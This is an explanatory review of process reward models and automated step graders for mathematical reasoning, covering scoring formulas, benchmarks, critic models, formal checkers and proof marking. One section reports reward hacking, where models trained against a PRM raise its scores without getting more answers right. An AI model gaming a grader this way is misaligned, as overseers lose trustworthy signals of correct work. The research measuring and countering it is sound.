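Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe a common input format. A program writes out the problem, the first step, a special marker, the second step, another marker, and so on. At each marker, the PRM produces a raw value for the word "Yes" and another for "No", and a formula converts the two into a score between 0 and 1:

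step score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw values are 3 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", the step scores 0.88. The PRM reads from left to right, so a score depends only on the problem and the solution up to that marker. One pass therefore produces all the scores. In the cosine solution, however, a correction in step 5 could not change the score of step 2.

Training adjusts the PRM to make the right label more probable. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM with a penalty for each step equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the human label. For a step that a labeller marked negative, the penalty was about 2.5 if the PRM assigned that label a probability of 0.08, and about 0.1 if it assigned 0.9. If the label is a fraction from sampled continuations, such as 3/8, the penalty is lowest when the PRM's score equals that fraction.

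Other PRMs replace the model's word-predicting output layer with a small classifier. Xiong and colleagues group both designs together because neither outputs an explanation for its verdict.

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM only on steps up to and including the first wrong one, so it was not trained to score steps after an error. To locate an error, a user sets a cut-off and finds the first step that scores below it. The team's large PRM was biased towards "positive", so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they treated a step as wrong if the PRM gave "negative" a probability of more than 20%.

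The PRM also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted the solution's plausible but false claim that there are five ways to exchange the same colour, out of 30 possible outcomes, which gives 1/6. Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

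### One score for a whole solution

To compare solutions, a PRM's user must combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes the minimum as the other common choice, and Li and colleagues use the average. Unlike the minimum, the product penalises length. If a solution has ten steps and each scores 0.95, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95.

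The table applies all three methods to invented scores.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | Two steps at 0.99, one at 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| C | Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The product ranks B first, although B has a doubtful step and A has none. The minimum ranks A first. The average ranks C above B, even though the PRM rates one of C's steps as almost certainly wrong, because C's nine good steps raise its average.

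Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions, which is partly justified. Lightman and colleagues' labels stop at the first error, so each score estimates the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The product therefore estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct, and a longer solution has more steps where an error can occur. The penalty becomes unfair if the PRM gives even trivial steps only 0.95.

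The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' test, where the PRM selected one solution to each of 500 problems. With neutral steps counted as positive, the selected answers were right 78.2% of the time using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. With neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The gap between the best and worst methods is four problems.

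### Choosing good answers and finding wrong steps

In this kind of test, called best-of-*N*, a model writes *N* solutions to a problem, the PRM selects the one with the highest score, and a program checks the final answer. Lightman and colleagues got their 78.2% in 2023 on MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. The result matters now mainly because it established PRMs. Their PRM's lead over an ORM, and over a majority vote among the final answers, grew with *N*. On one trigonometry problem, only about 0.1% of the model's attempts were right, or one or two in 1,860, but the PRM ranked a correct one first.

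The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right on 72.9% of questions, the ORM on 63.8% and the majority vote on 61.3%.

Best-of-*N* tests how well a PRM ranks solutions to the same problem, which is easier in some ways than judging their steps. If a right solution scores 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2, the PRM gets full credit for selecting the right one, although a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both. It would get the same credit if the scores were 0.9 and 0.8, although that cut-off would accept both. The PRM also gets full credit for selecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed steps. The result depends on the set of solutions too, because no PRM can succeed if every solution is wrong or fail if every final answer is right.

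*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the two abilities can diverge. It reports results for several PRMs on ProcessBench and in guided search, in which a model writes eight candidates for each next step and the PRM chooses one to keep. Like best-of-*N*, guided search is scored only on final answers. The table gives each PRM's average over the four parts of ProcessBench and, for guided search, over six sets of mathematics problems.

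| PRM | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | Guided search, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 46.8% |
| R-PRM-7B | 70.4 | 49.4% |

The Skywork PRM was 14 points worse than the second PRM at finding errors but slightly better at guiding a model to right answers. The exact order in the last column is uncertain because the differences are small and some of the problem sets are tiny, but the PRMs clearly differ much less there than on ProcessBench. Without a PRM, the same model was right 41.0% of the time with one attempt and 48.0% with a majority vote among eight, so only R-PRM did better than the vote.

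### Training a model against a PRM

Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a large set also tends to favor solutions that score well because of the grader's mistakes. On the easiest fifth of Lightman and colleagues' test problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, because larger sets contained more wrong solutions that the ORM rated highly. Their PRM did not have this problem.

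A model trained with a PRM's score as its reward can learn to produce whatever the PRM rates highly, whether or not the reasoning is sound, which researchers call reward hacking. Agrawal and colleagues trained small Qwen models with the product of a PRM's step scores as the reward. The scores rose quickly, while the share of correct final answers stayed almost flat. However, the problems were very hard, and their other training methods also produced hardly any correct answers, so the lack of improvement alone is weak evidence of reward hacking.

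A second PRM, not used in training, provides better evidence. It gave the trained model's solutions an average score of 0.03, while the PRM used as the reward gave them 0.51. On standard test problems, the damage was greater for the smaller model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 14.2% of a set of MATH problems after training on PRM scores, compared with 39.8% after training on final answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 61.0% and 61.7%.

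Agrawal and colleagues' own method uses the PRM only when all of a model's attempts at a problem have failed, and it rewards each step relative to the other steps in those attempts instead of by its absolute score. Under this method, the two PRMs disagreed much less, averaging 0.20 and 0.14. Once a model has trained on a PRM's scores, a high score from that PRM is poor evidence that the model's steps are valid, so an evaluation needs a different grader.

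### PRMs that estimate their own reliability

An ordinary PRM doesn't indicate when its scores can be trusted, partly because its training treats the success rate of a few sampled continuations as exact.

Li and colleagues' BetaPRM instead learns from the number of continuations that succeeded. For each step it predicts a range of plausible success rates, described by a mean, μ, and a concentration, κ. The mean serves as the usual step score, and the concentration determines how narrow the range is:

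uncertainty = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

For a step with a mean of 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.2 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 63. Training penalises a narrow range in the wrong place more heavily than a wide range, which encourages the PRM to predict a wide range when it cannot estimate the success rate well.

Li and colleagues choose among 16 solutions by averaging each solution's step scores and subtracting a penalty for each step whose uncertainty is too high. They compared this method with an ordinary PRM on four benchmarks, most of which include images. The share of right answers rose by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the base model.

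The uncertainty estimates can also save computation. In the adaptive version, a model writes a few solutions and stops if the best one's score minus a margin for uncertainty is higher than every other solution's score plus its own margin. Otherwise, it takes a promising rival, goes back to a weak or uncertain step and writes new continuations from there. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions and got more final answers right.

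BetaPRM's reliability estimate applies to the chance of success, not to the validity of the step. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as an ordinary PRM did.

### Graders that write an analysis first

A PRM judges each step in a single pass, however difficult the deduction, while a critic model can work through the deduction in writing before it gives a verdict. Xiong and colleagues measured how much this written analysis helps. Their StepWiser judge receives the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". They trained it with reinforcement learning on labels based on sampled continuations. The table compares StepWiser with simpler graders trained on the same kind of labels, using average balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

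| Grader | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained directly on the labels | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Analysis and verdict, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Writing an analysis added only 1.9 points for the smaller model, where nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but 12.6 points for the larger one. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model having more reasoning ability to apply to the judgement. A small judge trained on a fixed set of good analyses, without reinforcement learning, scored only 23.1, so writing an analysis was not enough by itself.

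The training data also needed equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Without them, the larger judge accepted steps too readily, and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. The best version, which used a different labelling rule, scored 61.9, or 64.1 with a majority vote among eight verdicts. A classifier trained on the same labels scored 39.7.

Shuaijie She and colleagues built R-PRM from the human labels in PRM800K. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote analyses of steps from the dataset, and the researchers kept those whose verdict agreed with the human label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 289,000 of these analyses, then trained it on pairs of analyses to prefer the one with the right verdict. To score a step, R-PRM writes ten separate analyses and averages the probability of "yes" at the end of each.

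R-PRM scored 70.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.0 for the Llama model that wrote its training examples. She et al. report a gain of 11.9 points over the best PRM trained on the same human labels. However, they list that PRM's average as 58.5 when its four scores average 56.5, so the gain is closer to 13.9. On PRMBench, R-PRM gained 8.5 points.

The second training stage made R-PRM stricter. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, it found the error in 60.2% of flawed solutions, up from 48.6%, but accepted only 67.8% of sound solutions, down from 77.3%. A grader can also do well without written analysis. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which returns only scores, did better than R-PRM on ProcessBench after training on far more data.

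Wu and colleagues designed OPV for the long output of reasoning models. Because it works on a short summary of the trace, it can read the whole solution at once and return the position of the first error with an explanation. In training, the verifier loses a point if it is wrong about whether the solution contains an error. If it correctly detects an error, its reward depends on how close it comes to the right step:

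reward = λ^(distance in steps), where λ is between 0 and 1

If λ were 0.5, naming the exact step would earn 1 and missing by one step would earn 0.5. Wu and colleagues also used the verifier to decide which solutions experts should label. It judged each solution several times, and most of the solutions sent to the experts had received conflicting verdicts. The experts produced more than 40,000 labels over several rounds.

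On Wu and colleagues' held-out set of 2,200 solutions, OPV had an F1 score of 83.1 for judging whether a solution was sound, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview and 75.5 for the model from which OPV was trained. OPV also gave the exact verdict, including the position of any error, for 71.9% of the solutions, compared with 61.0% for Qwen3-Max-Preview. On ProcessBench, however, Qwen3-Max-Preview was more accurate, at 84.4% to OPV's 80.9%. OPV's advantage may therefore depend partly on how similar the test is to its training data. When used alongside another reasoning model, OPV raised that model's accuracy on AIME 2025 problems from 55.2% to 73.3% as the computing budget grew.

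All three projects select or reward an analysis by its verdict. A critic model that rejects a wrong step for a mistaken reason therefore gets the same reward as one that finds the real error, so it can reach the right verdict through flawed reasoning, just as a solution can reach the right answer that way. The explanation is still useful to a person, who can check the objection instead of the whole solution.

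### Checking steps with a logic program

A formal checker applies fixed rules, so its verdict on a given input does not depend on a language model's judgement. But solutions are written in ordinary language, so a person or program first has to translate them into a formal language.

In LogicTrack, Hu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to translate a step's context, explanation and conclusion into SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. The solver Z3 then searches for a case in which the context and explanation are true but the conclusion is false. If no such case can exist, the conclusion follows. In the fraction problem, the last step goes from 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 to *x* = 14. Z3 would find that no number other than 14 satisfies the equation and accept the step. If the solution had concluded that *x* = 7, Z3 would find 14 as a counterexample.

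If the translation breaks the rules of SMT-LIB, GPT-4o-mini tries again, and after a fixed number of failures the step scores zero for validity. A step also scores zero if the solver proves the step's conclusion false. If the solver cannot decide, the step gets partial credit, because the solver's limits may be the cause.

A further check is that the assumptions come from the problem or from acceptable background knowledge and do not contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so given both *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, the solver would accept every step.

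When a step scored too low, LogicTrack had the model rewrite it. Averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks, the share of problems on which GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer and every step passed rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. The share with the right answer, whether or not every step passed, rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The first gain is harder to interpret because the same solver was used to select steps for rewriting and to determine which steps passed. Some of the new steps may have been easier to translate without being better reasoned.

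A failed check also doesn't prove that a step is wrong. Without LogicTrack, a small Gemini 2.5 model answered 81.0% of the problems correctly, yet 62.7% of its steps failed the check. Some of these steps were probably invalid, but others may have been badly translated or too difficult for the solver.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reduces the translation problem with a formal language close to ordinary mathematical writing. A language model translates the solution into this language and records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on, almost always four or fewer. A critic model then checks each conclusion against only those statements. It can use Z3 and the algebra and calculus program SymPy.

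Zhou and Zhang's system correctly judged whether a solution contained an error in 92.4% to 95.7% of cases when tested on four models' solutions to 500 MATH problems. The critic without the tools was right in 87.9% to 90.6%. Most of the solutions had correct final answers, so a grader that accepted everything might also have looked accurate. The system averaged 74.1 on ProcessBench, below the 78.3 of the best PRM in the comparison, although it did slightly better than that PRM on the OlympiadBench part.

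Zhou and Zhang also tried translating the solutions into Coq, an established language for computer-checked proofs. This method was right in only 2.2% to 6.8% of cases, far worse than guessing. This is probably because Coq rejects any proof with a gap, and solutions written for people leave out many small steps.

### Translation errors

A logic program checks the translation, which may not mean the same as the original step. In the face-mask solution, a translator could easily keep the multiplication 6 × 2 = 12 and drop the false statement about "2 days in a day". The checker would then correctly accept the multiplication, and the whole line would pass despite the false statement.

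Translation can also lead the checker to reject a valid step, for example if a translator wrote "7 less than three times the numerator" as 7 − 3*x*. Hu and colleagues use a second language-model check on the assumptions, but they instruct it to be lenient and report only clear conflicts. The solver's certainty therefore applies only after two language-model judgements.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude, shows what a complete machine check involves. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct on four grounds:

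1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The whole proof compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid according to Lean's own checking program and several others, including some in different programming languages.

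The first and third grounds concern meaning, which checking the deductions cannot settle. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and likewise explained why the formal statements express the intended theorems. He also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no other unproved assumption is hidden in the code.

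This proof was easier to check for meaning than an ordinary solution because it was already in Lean. People only had to compare the final theorems and the definitions they used with ordinary mathematics. In a prose solution, every step must be translated faithfully. If a translator got each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would translate a ten-step solution correctly only about 60% of the time.

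## How closely automated graders match human step labels

Researchers test an automated grader by running it on solutions that people have already labelled and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. The results depend heavily on the solutions being graded. One PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Material | Source of the errors | Grader's task |
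|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (2024) | 3,400 solutions, from grade school to olympiad | Models' own mistakes | Find the first wrong step, if any |
| PRMBench (2025) | 6,216 test cases, 83,456 step labels | GPT-4o inserted them | Judge every step |
| Hard2Verify (2025) | 200 solutions to competition problems, 1,860 steps | Models' own mistakes | Judge every step, or find the first wrong one |
| AgentProcessBench (2026) | 1,000 attempts at tool-use tasks, 8,509 steps | Models' own mistakes | Label every step +1, 0 or −1 |

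The original results on the first three benchmarks come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date. The results still show what makes steps hard to grade.

### Finding the first wrong step

In ProcessBench, a grader earns credit on a flawed solution only if it identifies the exact step where the first error occurs. Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs and general models prompted as critics. The table gives balanced F1 for some of them.

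| Grader | Type | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critic | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
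| o1-mini | critic | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The early PRMs did worse than the better critic models, especially on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B was 8 points behind GPT-4o on GSM8K but 32 points behind on Omni-MATH. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored only 11 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues think the critics did better because they can reason before giving a verdict, and suspect that labels based on sampled continuations were poor training data for many PRMs. Better training data later closed much of the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3, ahead of every critic in the table except o1-mini.

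### Inserted errors

PRMBench uses a different score, which combines one F1 score for recognising correct steps with another for recognising wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50. Of the 25 models Song and colleagues tested, an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model had the best score, 68.8. o1-mini matched it, but on a sample of only 394 test cases. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2, and people scored 83.8.

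The gap between people and models was widest for redundant and circular steps, where people scored 81.0, the best model 66.2, and the PRM with the best overall score 54.6. On the group of errors such as false statements and contradictions, the same PRM scored 73.9 and people scored 84.3. Redundant steps are often true, so part of the models' shortfall comes from the benchmark's rule against redundancy rather than from missed mistakes.

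Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem. The PRMs' success at picking right answers was almost uncorrelated with their PRMBench scores (−0.05). Chan and colleagues, however, report a correlation of 0.86 between scores on their multimodal reasoning benchmark and improvements on other tasks, so the relation may depend on the material and on how researchers use the PRM. The best multimodal PRMs that Chan and colleagues tested identified errors with only about 30% accuracy.

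### Competition proofs by stronger models

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test graders on the work of the leading models of 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from ten sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Problems that ask for a proof or another open-ended answer make up 78.5% of the benchmark, compared with 10.3% of ProcessBench. On these problems, a grader can't rely on remembering or calculating a short final answer.

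The table gives balanced F1 on three tasks. For the whole-solution task, a grader accepts a solution only if it accepts every step.

| Grader | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
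| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The last column uses the same task as ProcessBench, on which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0. The PRM's published percentages on Hard2Verify are consistent with a test on only about 100 of the 200 solutions, so its results there are less precise than the critics'.

Even GPT-5 was much better at detecting that a solution contained an error than at locating the first one. When it judged every step, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the first wrong step in only 107 of them.

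The wording of the prompt also affects how well graders locate the first error. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked for that step directly, and 75.7 when asked to judge every step, with the first one it rejected taken as its answer. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8. Pandit and colleagues suspect that judging each step makes a model inspect the solution more closely. However, the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

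### Passing nearly every step

Weak graders on Hard2Verify fail mainly by accepting wrong steps. The table shows how four critic models judged the 1,860 steps, alongside a hypothetical grader that accepts every step. Plain accuracy is the share of all steps judged correctly, calculated here from the published rates.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Plain accuracy | Balanced F1 |
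|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 85.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 61.4% | 18.4 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 58.1% | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B misses nine in ten wrong steps, but its plain accuracy is still 61% because most steps are correct. Plain accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rarer. In PRMBench, an average of 2.1 steps out of 13.4 are wrong, so a grader that accepted every step would be right about 84% of the time. GPT-4o accepts 82.9% of the correct steps and rejects 58.2% of the wrong ones, so its plain accuracy is about 79%, lower than that of a grader that accepts everything.

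The steps that automated graders wrongly accept often contain an incomplete argument. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap. Pandit and colleagues found that graders that caught more errors also tended to be better at solving very hard problems. They suggest that a grader may need some minimum ability to solve such problems. This is plausible because a grader that cannot tell what a complete proof requires has little basis for rejecting a fluent but incomplete one.

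Some models are too strict. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 0.8% of the sound solutions, so making graders stricter is not always an improvement. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to control a grader's strictness by altering its internal activations. The method improved results beyond what better prompts achieved. Prompts optimised for one benchmark did not transfer well to others, so a grader tuned on ProcessBench may be too lenient or too strict elsewhere.

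### Why the scores differ between benchmarks

Problem difficulty explains much of the variation. ProcessBench gives the clearest evidence because its four sets share the same task, annotation procedure and scoring rule. All but one of the models in Zheng and colleagues' main table do worse on both olympiad-level sets than on GSM8K. The skill of the model that wrote the solution probably matters too. Pandit and colleagues used the three models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions as graders, and all three caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

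Two other differences probably make Hard2Verify harder. Its annotators rejected steps that relied on unproved claims, which a grader with a more relaxed standard would accept. In ProcessBench, 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions end in a wrong answer, so a model that can solve the problem can detect that such a solution contains an error before finding the faulty step.

It is less clear whether inserted errors are easier or harder to detect than natural ones. An inserted error may stand out because it interrupts a sound solution, but GPT-4o wrote some of the errors in PRMBench specifically to look plausible. Skywork-PRM-7B was only 3 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on PRMBench but 36 points behind on ProcessBench. The inserted errors might explain why the gaps differ, but so might the scoring formula or the rule about redundant steps. None of these benchmarks has both kinds of error in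 solutions to the same problems, which would be needed to answer the question.

PRMBench takes its solutions from PRM800K, which uses MATH problems, so unusually hard mathematics does not explain its low scores. A high score on PRMBench would be weak evidence that a grader could check an olympiad proof.

### Steps taken by agents

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on AgentProcessBench, where each step is an agent's message or tool call. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, matched the human annotators' labels on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of attempts, it correctly located the first error or correctly found none. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same measures.

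These are plain accuracies, so they need a baseline. According to the benchmark's published statistics, about 63% of the steps are labelled +1, so a grader that gave every step that label would be about 63% accurate. Eight of the eleven open models did worse, so they must have mislabelled many correct steps as well as missing errors.

The strongest models still tended to give too many positive labels. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Fan and colleagues point out that a neutral step's value may become clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores the information it found.

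The best score, 81.6%, is close to the level of agreement between people. The original annotators had seen labels suggested by three language models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the attempts without these suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. That comparison uses a smaller sample, but it suggests limited room for improvement.

Some low scores may also reflect unfamiliarity with the labelling rules. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the attempts, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The training may have taught it what these annotators count as neutral, as well as how to recognise mistakes.

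### Models released in 2026

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on Hard2Verify. The table shows the share of wrong steps each model caught and its balanced F1 across all steps, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Grader | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 83.9 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 69.5 ± 3.7 |
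| GLM-5.2 | 55.5% | 69.4 ± 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 66.5 ± 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.3% | 65.4 ± 4.5 |

Apart from GPT-5.4, even these models missed more than a third of the wrong steps. But the scores are not comparable with those from 2025, because Wang and colleagues used a different prompt. They asked graders to list specific defects, with the location and severity of each, instead of giving a verdict on every step. The older gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the original prompt and 65.4 with the new one, perhaps because Wang and colleagues told graders to leave out vague objections.

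With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8. The newer model may be no better at this task, or some of the remaining disagreements may be mistakes in the human labels. When Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that human graders had accepted and GPT-5 had rejected, they found that the model was often right. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a fresh review of the disputed steps.

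Long reasoning traces are harder to grade than finished solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 on DeltaBench, which contains such traces from mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

### Extra computation

A grader can use more computation by reasoning for longer or by judging the same solution several times. Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped, with gpt-oss-120B improving from 61.5 to 74.6 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. A majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than one quick verdict, and far worse than a single verdict after long reasoning. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a solution is a sequential task, which benefits more from careful thought about each step than from many quick judgements.

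Results from 2026 suggest that the majority vote was part of the problem. If a grader finds a particular error in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight attempts finds it but only a 6% chance that at least five do. A majority vote therefore discards most of the objections that a lenient grader raises only occasionally.

Wang and colleagues found that graders in groups of three to five seldom flagged exactly the same wrong steps, so majority voting caught only 38% to 63% of them. Rejecting every step that any grader had flagged worked much better, and so did having the graders defend or withdraw their objections before another model wrote the group's verdict. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after such a discussion, 13 points more than the best copy alone. Pooling the objections without discussion gave most of the same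 gain and did better in two of six groups, so the discussion itself added little accuracy. Its main benefit was a single list of defects without duplicates.

Pooling the results of several runs also adds false alarms. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and rejected a step if the model marked it wrong in any run. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps but rejected more correct ones than a single run did. To reduce the false alarms, they had the model rewrite each proof as self-contained parts, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each part separately. With eight runs, this method caught about as many errors as direct grading and wrongly rejected 28% fewer steps per proof.

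Research mathematics remains much harder to grade. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors. A smaller test used the stronger GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors identified by expert referees when given the rewritten proofs, and 54% when given the originals.

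### Models grading their own work

Hard2Verify allows a direct test of self-grading because the three models that wrote its solutions can also grade them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted correct steps more often in its own solutions, but its rate varied less. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps, whichever model wrote them.

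Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's. Gemini's poor grading of its own work may therefore be at least partly because its mistakes were harder to spot, and not only because it has a blind spot for its own reasoning. GPT-5 did not have the same trouble with its own solutions, so models are not always most lenient when grading themselves.

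### Whether checking is easier than solving

If checking a solution is easier than writing one, a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. To test this, Pandit and colleagues had models grade their own solutions. For each solution, they compared the percentage of steps the model had written correctly with the percentage it graded correctly. The second was usually higher. They conclude that checking tends to be easier, and that graders may not need to be as capable as the models they grade.

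Comparing a model's accuracy in grading steps with its accuracy in writing them sets a low bar for the grader. Suppose a model writes ten steps and six are correct. If it then accepts all ten, its grading accuracy is 60%, the same as its writing accuracy. If it rejects one of the four incorrect steps and accepts the other nine, its grading accuracy rises to 70%. That result would count as evidence that checking is easier than writing, although the grader missed three of the four errors.

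Claude Sonnet 4 rejected fewer than half of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, and it was especially poor at finding errors in the stronger models' solutions. A more demanding test would measure how many errors a grader catches in a stronger model's work at a fixed rate of false alarms.

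## Grading whole proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so a grader has to combine judgements about individual steps into one mark for the whole proof. Counting the correct steps would work badly, because a single false lemma can ruin a proof whose other thirty steps are correct, while a missing remark about a trivial case may do little harm. Many graders therefore weigh the steps using a marking scheme, a list written for each problem of what earns or loses points.

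### From steps to points

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A polynomial *P* of degree *n* has no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some fixed *k* smaller than *n*, every divisor of *P* of degree *k* has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that *P* has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction in four stages.

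| Stage | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case *n* = *k* + 1 | 1 |
| Divide *P* by each of its *n* linear factors. Each quotient has a zero coefficient in one of only *n* − 2 positions, so two quotients share a position | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have distinct real roots only | 2 |

A proof that doesn't justify the first stage can earn at most 6 points in total, one with a flawed final stage at most 5, and one that stops after the second stage at most 3. Graders deduct a point for minor gaps. A proof that only states theorems or works through particular examples earns nothing.

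Suppose a model completes the first three stages and makes a serious error in the last, where its partial work earns one point. The points add up to 6, but the limit lowers the mark to 5. This marking scheme differs from step accuracy in two ways. Routine algebra earns no separate credit, so a model can't raise its mark by spreading the algebra over more lines. How many points an error loses also depends on how much the argument needs that step, regardless of how many steps follow it.

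### Verdicts, points and levels

The simplest scale has two values, correct and incorrect. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges used it to label 5,062 proofs by six models. All the judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They received written guidelines on which omissions a correct proof may contain. They could decline to judge a proof or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for under 3% of the proofs.

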